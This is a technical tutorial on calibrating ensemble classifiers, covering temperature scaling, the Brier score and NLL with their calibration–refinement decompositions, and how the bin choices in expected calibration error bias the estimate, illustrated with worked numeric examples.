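# Calibration of ensemble predictions: temperature scaling, Brier score, negative log-likelihood and expected calibration error

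## Classifier ensembles and what it means for their probabilities to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class the input might belong to. An ensemble is a group of such classifiers, called members, that all work on the same task. It usually combines them by averaging their probabilities. People build ensembles partly because the average tends to be right more often than a single member, and partly because they want to act on the probabilities. A doctor, for example, treats a 60% chance of disease differently from a 95% chance. This only makes sense if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcomes occur. If a calibrated classifier gives 80% to its answer on each of a hundred images, about eighty of the answers should be right.

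The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table comparing 123 rain forecasts with the rain that fell, reproduced in *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a way to score such forecasts that is still in use. Machine learning researchers took up the question in earnest in 2016 and 2017, when one group proposed ensembles of neural networks as a source of trustworthy probabilities and another found that the best single networks of the time were highly overconfident.

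### From raw scores to an averaged prediction

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and logits of 0 and 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), the exponentials are 1 and 4, so the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Adding the same number to both logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.8, is the confidence.

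An ensemble of $M$ members has $M$ such probability vectors for each input. The averaged prediction is their arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool:

$$p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M}{M}$$

The ensemble averages its members' probabilities after the softmax, not their logits. Suppose one member assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to three classes and another assigns (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so the ensemble predicts the same class as the first member, but with less confidence than either member had in its own prediction.

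### How members come to differ

Averaging identical networks doesn't change the prediction, so the members of an ensemble have to make different mistakes. The simplest way to make them differ is to start training each one from different random weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used this approach in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks separately (five by default) on all the training data, each with its own starting weights and random ordering of the examples, and averaged their probabilities equally. They decided against bagging, the older practice of training each member on a random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bagging made the results worse in their experiments.

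Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so several methods build an ensemble with less training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, get all their members from a single training run. They let the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes, fall smoothly to almost zero, save a copy of the weights, and then abruptly raise the rate so that the network leaves the solution it had settled into. Repeating this cycle over 300 passes through the data yields six snapshots. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training; if it stays on at test time, each pass through the network acts as a slightly different member. Test-time augmentation uses a single network and averages its predictions for several cropped or mirrored copies of the same image. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain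 Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, treat all of these as one procedure with different sources of randomness, since each ends by averaging predictions in the same way.

Some sources of randomness produce more variety than others. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, counted how often two networks name different classes for the same test image. Copies saved during one training run mostly agreed, as did networks sampled around the end of one run by dropout or random changes to the weights. Networks from different random starts disagreed much more at comparable accuracy. The saved copies came from ordinary training runs, without the learning-rate jumps used in snapshot ensembles, so this is not quite a test of that method. The jumps do seem to matter. Huang and colleagues trained a 100-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.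 The error rate was 19.25% for a single network, 19.30% for an ensemble of snapshots taken without the jumps, and 17.41% for one taken with them.

### Three strengths of calibration

With more than two classes, "the probabilities match the frequencies" can mean at least three things. For example, a classifier might assign iris flowers to the species setosa, versicolor or virginica.

- Top-label calibration concerns the confidence alone: among all flowers for which the largest probability is 0.7, 70% belong to the predicted species.
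- Classwise calibration concerns each class separately: among all flowers that get a probability of 0.2 for virginica, 20% are virginica, whichever species came out on top.
- Full calibration concerns the whole vector: among all flowers that get exactly 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three species, the species occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time.

In symbols, with $Y$ for the true class, full calibration requires $P(Y = k \mid p) = p_k$ for every class $k$ and every vector $p$ that the classifier produces. It implies the two weaker conditions. It's tempting to think of classwise calibration as a middle rung that implies the top-label kind, but it doesn't. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

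| Predicted probabilities | Actual number in each class |
| --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Every class passes its own check. The first class, for instance, gets 0.4 in twenty cases and occurs in eight of them. But in the twenty cases where 0.4 is the largest probability (the top two rows), the predicted class is right in only 4 + 3 = 7, or 35%. Wu and Gales (2021) state more generally in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that neither of the two weaker conditions implies the other.

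A classifier can also pass both weaker checks and fail the full one. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) constructs one with six equally common predictions, each a reordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. When it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), and when it predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Pooling cases by confidence or by class cancels the errors. This could matter in practice, as in the paper's example of a car whose camera system reports "no creature" with probability 0.9. The car should perhaps drive differently depending on whether the remaining 0.1 is on "person" or "animal", but the confidence is the same either way.

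Most work on neural networks nevertheless checks calibration only for the top label, because with many classes there is never enough data to see which labels follow each vector of predicted probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) calls the top-label condition "slightly weaker" than the full one. Silva Filho and colleagues call it much weaker, which seems fairer for a problem with a thousand classes, because the top-label condition then ignores 999 of the probabilities.

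Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both state that the three conditions coincide for two classes. This holds if one checks the confidence separately for each predicted class, but it can fail if one pools the classes. For example, suppose a classifier gives 0.8 to class 1 and 0.8 to class 0 equally often, and is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. Its average accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated when the classes are pooled.

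None of these conditions requires a classifier to tell inputs apart. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated in all three senses, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. More generally, Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that reporting the class frequencies among inputs that share a feature, however crude, gives a calibrated classifier. Calibrated classifiers therefore range from the constant forecast, where the feature is the same for every input, to the best classifier possible, where the feature keeps all the information in the input. Brier already warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often they fall near 0 or 1.

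### Reliability diagrams, overconfidence and underconfidence

A neural network rarely gives two inputs exactly the same probability, so we cannot check these definitions directly. The standard tool is the reliability diagram, which groups similar predictions into bins. For the top label, each bin covers a range of confidence, and the diagram plots the bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. A point below the diagonal means the classifier is overconfident in that bin, with confidence higher than its accuracy, and a point above the diagonal means it is underconfident.

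For a single event such as rain, the horizontal axis shows the predicted probability of the event and the vertical axis shows how often it happened. In Hallenbeck's table, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is 53%, so that point lies a little above the diagonal. Overconfident probabilities are too extreme in both directions, so in this version of the diagram the points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left.

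These diagrams are easy to misread. Some authors plot each point at the centre of its bin and not at the average prediction. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with two bins and eight forecasts, in which the event happens once after four forecasts of 0 and three times after four forecasts of 1. The bin centres are 0.25 and 0.75, so both points land on the diagonal, although every forecast was 0 or 1 and a quarter of them were wrong. The diagram also depends on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew diagrams for one set of rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three very different pictures. They had only 86 forecasts, but bins with few predictions are common in larger datasets as well. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so many authors print a histogram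 of the confidences beside it.

The best-known diagrams of this kind are in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compares LeNet, a small five-layer network of a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Making networks deeper or wider made calibration worse, as did weakening the penalty on large weights. The paper's explanation is that a big network comes to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, after which training can still reduce the loss by making the predictions more confident.

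That was true in 2017, but it does not hold for all image classifiers. Minderer and colleagues found newer designs such as the Vision Transformer well calibrated by comparison. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that more recent networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members lowers confidence, which improves calibration when the members are overconfident but worsens it otherwise.

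### Training, validation and test data

All of these checks need labelled data that the network has not trained on. Researchers therefore split their data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choices made during or after training, and a test set used only for the final measurements. For example, they use the validation set to fit the temperature, a single number that rescales the logits to raise or lower confidence. Fitting it on the test set would make the calibration look better than it is.

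Some benchmarks come with only a training set and a test set, so the validation data must come from one of them. Ashukha and colleagues point out that if it comes from the training set, the resulting networks can't be compared fairly with networks trained on the full set. Taking it from the test set avoids this problem but makes the measurements noisier. To reduce the noise, they split the test set into random halves, fit the temperature on each half and measure on the other, and average over five such splits. Minderer and colleagues split only once, using 20% of ImageNet's public validation images to fit the temperature and the other 80% to measure.

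If each member of an ensemble holds out a different part of the data, the members become more varied, but there may be no examples that were held out by all of them and could be used to check the averaged prediction. If they all hold out the same part, no member trains on it. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the held-out parts partly overlap.

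### An example with two classifiers

In a simple example, two classifiers predict a label that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Each classifier receives its own signal, also 0 or 1, which matches the label 80% of the time. Given the label, the signals are independent, so whether one is wrong does not affect the chance that the other is wrong. Each classifier outputs a probability of 0.8 for label 1 if its signal is 1, and 0.2 if its signal is 0.

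Both classifiers are calibrated. The label and the signal are both 1 in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cases, and the label is 0 while the signal is 1 in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases. So when a classifier outputs 0.8, the label is 1 in 40 cases out of 50, which is 80%. The same holds for label 0 by symmetry. Each classifier always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. (A classifier that ignored the signals and always output 0.5 would be calibrated too, and right half the time.)

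The two signals agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so in 68% of cases altogether. In the other 32% they disagree, and the average falls exactly in the middle:

| First classifier | Second classifier | Share of cases | Averaged prediction for label 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 16% | 0.5 |
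| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 0.5 |

At a probability of 0.5, the two labels are equally likely, so either choice is right half the time. If two networks are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently, they agree in 68% of cases. Members of a real ensemble usually learn from the same examples and share many of their mistakes, so they would typically agree more often.

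## Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

In the example with two classifiers, the average stays at 0.8 or 0.2 when they agree and is 0.5 when they disagree. To decide whether averaging improves the predictions, we need to measure how good the probabilities are. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. The two usual measures are the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. Both compare each prediction with the true class and average the results over all predictions. Lower values are better.

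The NLL depends only on the probability given to the true class. For $n$ predictions, where $p_{i,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ in prediction $i$ and $y_i$ is the true class,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a prediction is 0 if the true class was given a probability of 1, 0.223 if it was given 0.8 and 1.609 if it was given 0.2. Other names for NLL are log loss, cross-entropy and the ignorance score. Some papers drop the minus sign and report the log-likelihood, for which higher is better.

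The Brier score is a squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. With two classes it is enough to follow the probability $p$ of class 1 and an outcome $y$ that is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A prediction of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the label is 1 and 0.64 if it is 0.

Each classifier in the example gives the true label a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest. Its NLL is therefore 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500, and its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160. For the averaged prediction there are three possibilities: both classifiers are right (64% of cases), both are wrong (4%), or they disagree (32%). The NLL is 0.64 × 0.223 + 0.04 × 1.609 + 0.32 × 0.693 = 0.429, and the Brier score, computed the same way, is 0.131. The average beats both of its members on both scores. (Always answering 0.5 would give 0.693 and 0.250.)

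### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose class 1 occurs with probability $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$. A score is proper if no report has a better expected value than $p = q$, and strictly proper if every other report is worse. For the NLL, the expected value and its slope are

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $p = q$. For the Brier score, multiplying out gives

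$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no influence on the second term, and the first is zero only at $p = q$.

The absolute difference between $p$ and $y$ lacks this property. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.3 for reporting certain rain. Such incentives mattered a good deal when the forecasters were people. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that early work treated scores as a reward system for experts, whose stated probabilities should not depend on how they are rewarded. The error rate is proper, because naming the likelier class is always best, but it is not strictly proper. With two classes, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same class lead to the same answer and so to the same score.

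Most neural networks, including the overconfident ones of 2017, are trained by minimising NLL, so training with a proper score evidently isn't enough to make a network calibrated. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) notes that strict propriety is a property of the objective and guarantees nothing about a trained model on new data.

### Confident errors

The two scores differ most when a classifier gives the true class a very small probability:

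| Probability given to the true class | NLL | Brier score (two classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

The Brier score of a confident error is already close to its maximum when the true class gets a probability of 0.01, whereas the NLL grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A single prediction of exactly 0 for a class that then occurs makes the NLL of the whole test set infinite. Rounding alone can cause this. Brom and Weigang studied Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among options described in text and reports each probability to the nearest hundredth. In roughly three out of four answers, it gives one option 1.00 and all the others 0, so the NLL is infinite if even one of these answers is wrong.

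For this reason *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, uses the Brier score as its main measure and NLL only as a secondary one. But boundedness is a drawback when rare events matter. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1%, and two forecasters say 0.01% and 1.99%. Both are off by the same amount, so their expected Brier scores are equal. The expected NLL exceeds its minimum by about 0.036 for the first and 0.003 for the second. Someone insuring against the accident would probably prefer the NLL, since the first forecast understates the risk a hundredfold and the second overstates it only about twofold.

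With three or more classes, the Brier score also depends on how the classifier divides probability among the wrong classes. If the true class gets a probability of 0.6, the NLL is 0.51 regardless of this division. The Brier score, summed over the classes, is 0.32 if one wrong class gets the other 0.4 and 0.24 if two wrong classes get 0.2 each.

### Three conventions for the Brier score

That sum over classes is one of at least three quantities called the Brier score. Brom and Weigang use the sum itself, while Ashukha and colleagues divide it by the number of classes $K$. For two classes, Bröcker uses the one-sided version given above, which counts only the probability of class 1. The squared difference for class 0 always equals the one for class 1, so the sum is twice the one-sided score.

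| Convention | Worst possible value | Each classifier in the example | Equal probabilities for 1,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed over classes | 2 | 0.320 | 0.999 |
| Divided by the number of classes | 2/K | 0.160 | 0.000999 |
| One-sided (two classes only) | 1 | 0.160 | – |

The choice of convention doesn't affect how methods compare on a single dataset, because it multiplies every method's score by the same factor, but scores from papers that use different conventions can't be compared directly. Under the second convention, a classifier that assigns the same probability to all thousand ImageNet classes gets a Brier score of 0.001, which could be mistaken for an excellent result. Bröcker also lists a quadratic score equal to the summed Brier score minus 1, so a perfect forecast gets −1. All the values in the example with two classifiers are one-sided.

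### Calibration error and refinement error

The formula that showed the Brier score to be proper can also be used to split it into two parts. Take all the cases in which a classifier predicts the same probability $p$, and let $c$ be the frequency with which class 1 occurs among them. The average Brier score of these cases is $(p-c)^2 + c(1-c)$, by the same algebra as before with $c$ in place of $q$. Averaging over all the predictions gives

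$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(p-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[c(1-c)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The calibration error is zero if every prediction matches its frequency. The refinement error is small if the classifier sorts the cases into groups in which nearly all the outcomes are the same.

Bröcker derived the split for every strictly proper score and any number of classes. Let $s(p,q)$ be the expected score of the report $p$ when the classes occur with probabilities $q$. The least anyone can expect to pay is $s(q,q)$, which he calls the entropy of $q$, and the extra cost of reporting $p$ is the divergence $d(p,q) = s(p,q) - s(q,q)$. Propriety means that the divergence is never negative. Among the cases with prediction $p$, the average score is then

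$$s(p,c) = d(p,c) + s(c,c)$$

and averaging over the predictions gives calibration error plus refinement error as before. For the NLL, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k c_k \ln (c_k/p_k)$, and the entropy is Shannon's, $-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$.

Meteorologists found the split for the Brier score decades earlier. Sanders published the version with two terms in 1963, and Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divided the second term, refinement error, into uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of the event, and resolution measures how far the frequencies $c$ lie from that overall frequency. Murphy's remaining term, reliability, is the calibration error, so the name is confusing because a lower value is better.

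Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who always says 30% has a calibration error of zero and a refinement error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A second forecaster says 100% on a quarter of days and 0% on the rest, and each of the two forecasts is right 90% of the time. Both differ from the observed frequency of rain by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01, and the refinement error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but has less than half the Brier score, 0.10 against 0.21. The first has the lower NLL, 0.61 against infinity.

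### What recalibration can change

Replacing every 100% with 90% and every 0% with 10% eliminates the rival's calibration error and lowers its Brier score to 0.09. Replacing predictions by a fixed rule that uses only the prediction itself is called recalibration.

No such rule could bring the rival below 0.09. A recalibration can give a new probability to each group of cases that shared a prediction, but it cannot tell apart the cases within a group. Since the score is proper, the best new probability for a group is the frequency $c$ observed there, and what remains after that replacement is exactly the refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved this for any proper score and any number of classes. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ ranges over all possible recalibrations, then

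$$\text{refinement error of } f = \min_g \; \text{score of } g(f)$$

A one-to-one recalibration never turns two different predictions into the same one, so it doesn't change which inputs share a prediction or how often each class occurs among them. The refinement error therefore stays the same. Temperature scaling is an example, since applying the temperature $1/T$ afterwards undoes the temperature $T$.

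If the recalibration merges groups, the refinement error stays the same or rises. Suppose two equally common groups have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average refinement error is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, but after a merger the frequency is 0.7 and the refinement error is 0.21. The error never falls because applying a second recalibration $h$ after $g$ amounts to a single recalibration of $f$, which cannot score better than the best single recalibration of $f$. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert likewise say that statistics can always correct the reliability of weather forecasts but can't improve their resolution.

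The two errors are hard to measure on real data because a neural network hardly ever repeats a prediction. On a finite test set, each group of cases with the same prediction would contain one case, with a frequency of 0 or 1. The refinement error would then be zero, and the whole score would count as calibration error. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that even with larger groups, the split gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues avoid this by recalibrating with only a single temperature. They treat the score that remains as the refinement error and the reduction as calibration error. One temperature can't correct every miscalibration, so this method tends to overestimate the refinement error.

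### What a better score can mean

If recalibrating a classifier lowers its proper score, its calibration error must have fallen, because recalibration cannot reduce the refinement error. *CalArena* gives this as the reason to judge recalibration methods by the change in a proper score. Judging them this way also prevents a method from doing well by replacing all predictions with the overall class frequencies.

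Two different classifiers, or an ensemble and one of its members, usually differ in both errors, so the score alone doesn't show which error changed. Bröcker points out that if forecasts may be miscalibrated, we can't tell which of two forecasters will score better, even when one has strictly more information than the other.

In practice, calibration error can rise while refinement error falls. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The NLL on held-out images was lowest when neither error was at its minimum, and the refinement error was lowest later in training, when the NLL was already rising. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained ensembles of eight networks on Covertype, a table of about 581,000 records in seven classes. They chose the penalty on large weights once by the NLL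 of single networks and once by the NLL of the whole ensemble. The second choice lowered the ensemble's error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% and its NLL from 0.084 to 0.083, but raised its expected calibration error, a measure based on bins of similar confidence, from 0.001 to 0.004. These differences are small, but a reader who saw only the NLL would have wrongly inferred that calibration had improved.

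In large comparisons, more accurate models mostly get better scores. Ashukha and colleagues compared many kinds of ensembles and single networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in 2020. The correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86. It rose above 0.95 when they used the calibrated log-likelihood, which is computed after fitting each method's best temperature on separate data. This may be because fitting the temperature removes much of the calibration error and leaves the refinement error, which measures how well a classifier separates the classes and is therefore close to what accuracy measures. Log-likelihood and the Brier score were also highly correlated, though not equivalent. Still, a correlation across dozens of models of very different quality is weak evidence about two methods of nearly equal accuracy, which are often the ones researchers want to compare.

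### Why averaging improves the score

The average in the example beat its members on both scores, and some of this was bound to happen. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the members' probabilities for class 1 and $p$ their mean. Write each member's error as $p_m - y = (p_m - p) + (p - y)$, square it, and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

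$$(p-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-p)^2$$

The ensemble's Brier score is the members' average score minus a term that measures how much they disagree. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, call this the ambiguity decomposition and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). With more than two classes, one sums the same equation over the classes. The decomposition holds for each individual prediction, whether or not the members are calibrated or independent.

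For the NLL, the argument uses Jensen's inequality. The curve $-\ln p$ bends upwards, so its value at the mean of several points is never above the mean of its values at those points. If $p_m$ is now the probability that member $m$ gives to the true class, the exact relation is

$$-\ln p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (-\ln p_m) - \ln\frac{p}{(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_M)^{1/M}}$$

The last term compares the ordinary mean with the geometric mean, which is never larger. Unlike the disagreement term of the Brier score, it depends on which class is true. If two members give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, averaging lowers the NLL by 0.043 when class 1 occurs and by 0.294 when it doesn't. It lowers the Brier score by 0.04 in both cases. Wood and colleagues show that averaging the members' logits instead of their probabilities gives a term for the NLL that doesn't depend on the label.

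The ensemble is guaranteed to score at least as well as the average of its members, but not as well as the best of them. Averaging one classifier from the example with another that always predicts 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.1825, which is better than the members' average of 0.205 but worse than the 0.160 of the good classifier alone. There is no such guarantee for accuracy. If three members each answer a different one of three yes-or-no questions correctly, the majority is wrong on all three.

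Seeking disagreement for its own sake would also be a mistake, because changes that increase it can make the members worse. Wood and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units) and ensembles of larger ones (100) to recognise handwritten digits, combining the members' predictions by the geometric mean. The small networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower NLL because its members were individually better.

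In the example, the classifiers disagree in 32% of cases, and when they do, each prediction is 0.3 from the mean. The disagreement term is 0.32 × 0.3² = 0.0288, which is the difference between the Brier scores of 0.1600 and 0.1312. For the NLL, the term is 0.32 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.071, the difference between 0.500 and 0.429.

The improvement does not extend to calibration. When both classifiers say 0.8, the label is 1 in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%, but the average still says 0.8. Splitting the Brier scores gives:

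| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each classifier | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.0136 | 0.1176 | 0.1312 |

Averaging two perfectly calibrated classifiers has produced a miscalibrated one with a better score. The refinement error fell by 0.0424, about three times as much as the calibration error rose.

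## How expected calibration error is computed and how its bins change it

The averaged prediction in the example has only two levels of confidence, 0.8 and 0.5, so its calibration error was easy to work out. For real networks, researchers usually summarize the bins of a reliability diagram in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the most popular measure of calibration in machine learning. Its value depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, sometimes enough to change which of two methods looks better calibrated.

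### From confidences to a single number

To compute the ECE, note the confidence of every prediction in the test set and whether the predicted class was right. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, and in each bin find the gap between the accuracy and the mean confidence, ignoring its sign. Then multiply each gap by the bin's share of all predictions and add up the results. With $n$ predictions in $B$ bins, of which $n_b$ fall in bin $b$,

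$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the ECE in 2015. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the original description did not specify how to form the bins or how to handle more than two classes. Most later papers follow Guo and colleagues, who used only the probability of the predicted class and 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1.

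Each classifier in the example is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. The averaged prediction has two occupied bins:

| Confidence | Share of cases | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (classifiers agree) | 68% | 94.1% | 0.141 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 (classifiers disagree) | 32% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Its ECE is therefore 0.096, or 9.6%.

Some papers square the gaps, average them and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example this comes to 0.116, the square root of the Brier score's calibration error of 0.0136. The two versions aren't interchangeable, though papers call both ECE.

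The ECE estimates the true calibration error, which is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy at exactly that confidence, over all the inputs it might receive. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) suggest reading the E as "estimated" rather than "expected", because a number computed from a finite test set is not an expectation. The estimate can be too low or too high, for different reasons.

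### Gaps that cancel

Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in each half. But if all the predictions share one bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each half, the ECE is 0.1.

A small rearrangement of the formula makes it clear what happens. Let $c_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be its confidence. Multiplying a bin's gap by $n_b$ gives the sum of the differences $c_i - p_i$ in that bin, so

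$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big|\sum_{i \in b}(c_i - p_i)\Big|$$

Inside a bin, positive and negative differences offset each other before the absolute value is taken. Splitting a bin in two therefore either raises the ECE or leaves it unchanged. Going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 splits every bin, so the ECE can't fall. Going from 10 to 15 moves some of the bin edges, so the ECE can rise or fall.

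Putting all cases in a single bin gives the smallest possible value, which is the difference between overall accuracy and mean confidence. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, proved that the true calibration error is never below this difference. For the averaged prediction in the example, the overall accuracy is 0.8 and the mean confidence is 0.704, so a single bin gives 0.096 again. The number of bins makes no difference here because there is no overconfident group of cases to offset the underconfident one.

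At the other extreme, every prediction has its own bin, and the ECE becomes the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome. This is the improper score from the previous section, which a forecaster can improve by exaggerating. If a calibrated classifier's confidences are all very close to 0.8 but not identical, this ECE is about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same predictions could therefore have an ECE of almost 0 or 0.32, depending only on the bins.

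Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel even within bins of ordinary width. With ten equal-width bins, predictions with confidences of 0.92 and 0.99 share a bin, and a network might well be underconfident at one and overconfident at the other. Nixon and colleagues warn that when a new method lowers the ECE, it can be hard to tell whether calibration has improved or more of these errors are canceling.

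With unlimited test data, cancellation would be the only source of error. Roelofs and colleagues report that Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in 2019 that any binned version of the calibration error then underestimates the true one. In practice test data are limited, which pushes the ECE upward.

### Noise in small bins

Consider a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin with $n_b$ predictions, all with a confidence close to $p$. Each prediction is right with probability $p$, so the number of right answers varies between test sets like the number of heads in $n_b$ tosses of a biased coin. The bin's accuracy has a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. Unless the bin is very small, its distribution is roughly normal, and a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap is therefore about

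$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\, n_b}}$$

where $\pi$ is the usual 3.14. The true gap is zero, but the ECE ignores signs, so accidental gaps in different bins add up and do not offset each other.

For confidences around 0.9, $p(1-p)$ is 0.09. If there are 10,000 test cases in 15 bins of equal size, each bin holds 667 of them and the expected gap is 0.9%. In 100 bins of 100 cases each, it is 2.4%. These are also the expected values of the ECE, since every bin has the same expected gap. A perfectly calibrated classifier would thus get:

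| Test cases | ECE with 15 bins | ECE with 100 bins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The approximation is poor when bins have as few as ten cases, and the exact value in the top right corner is 7.0%. The noise grows with the square root of $B/n$, so using four times as many bins doubles it, and using four times as many test cases halves it.

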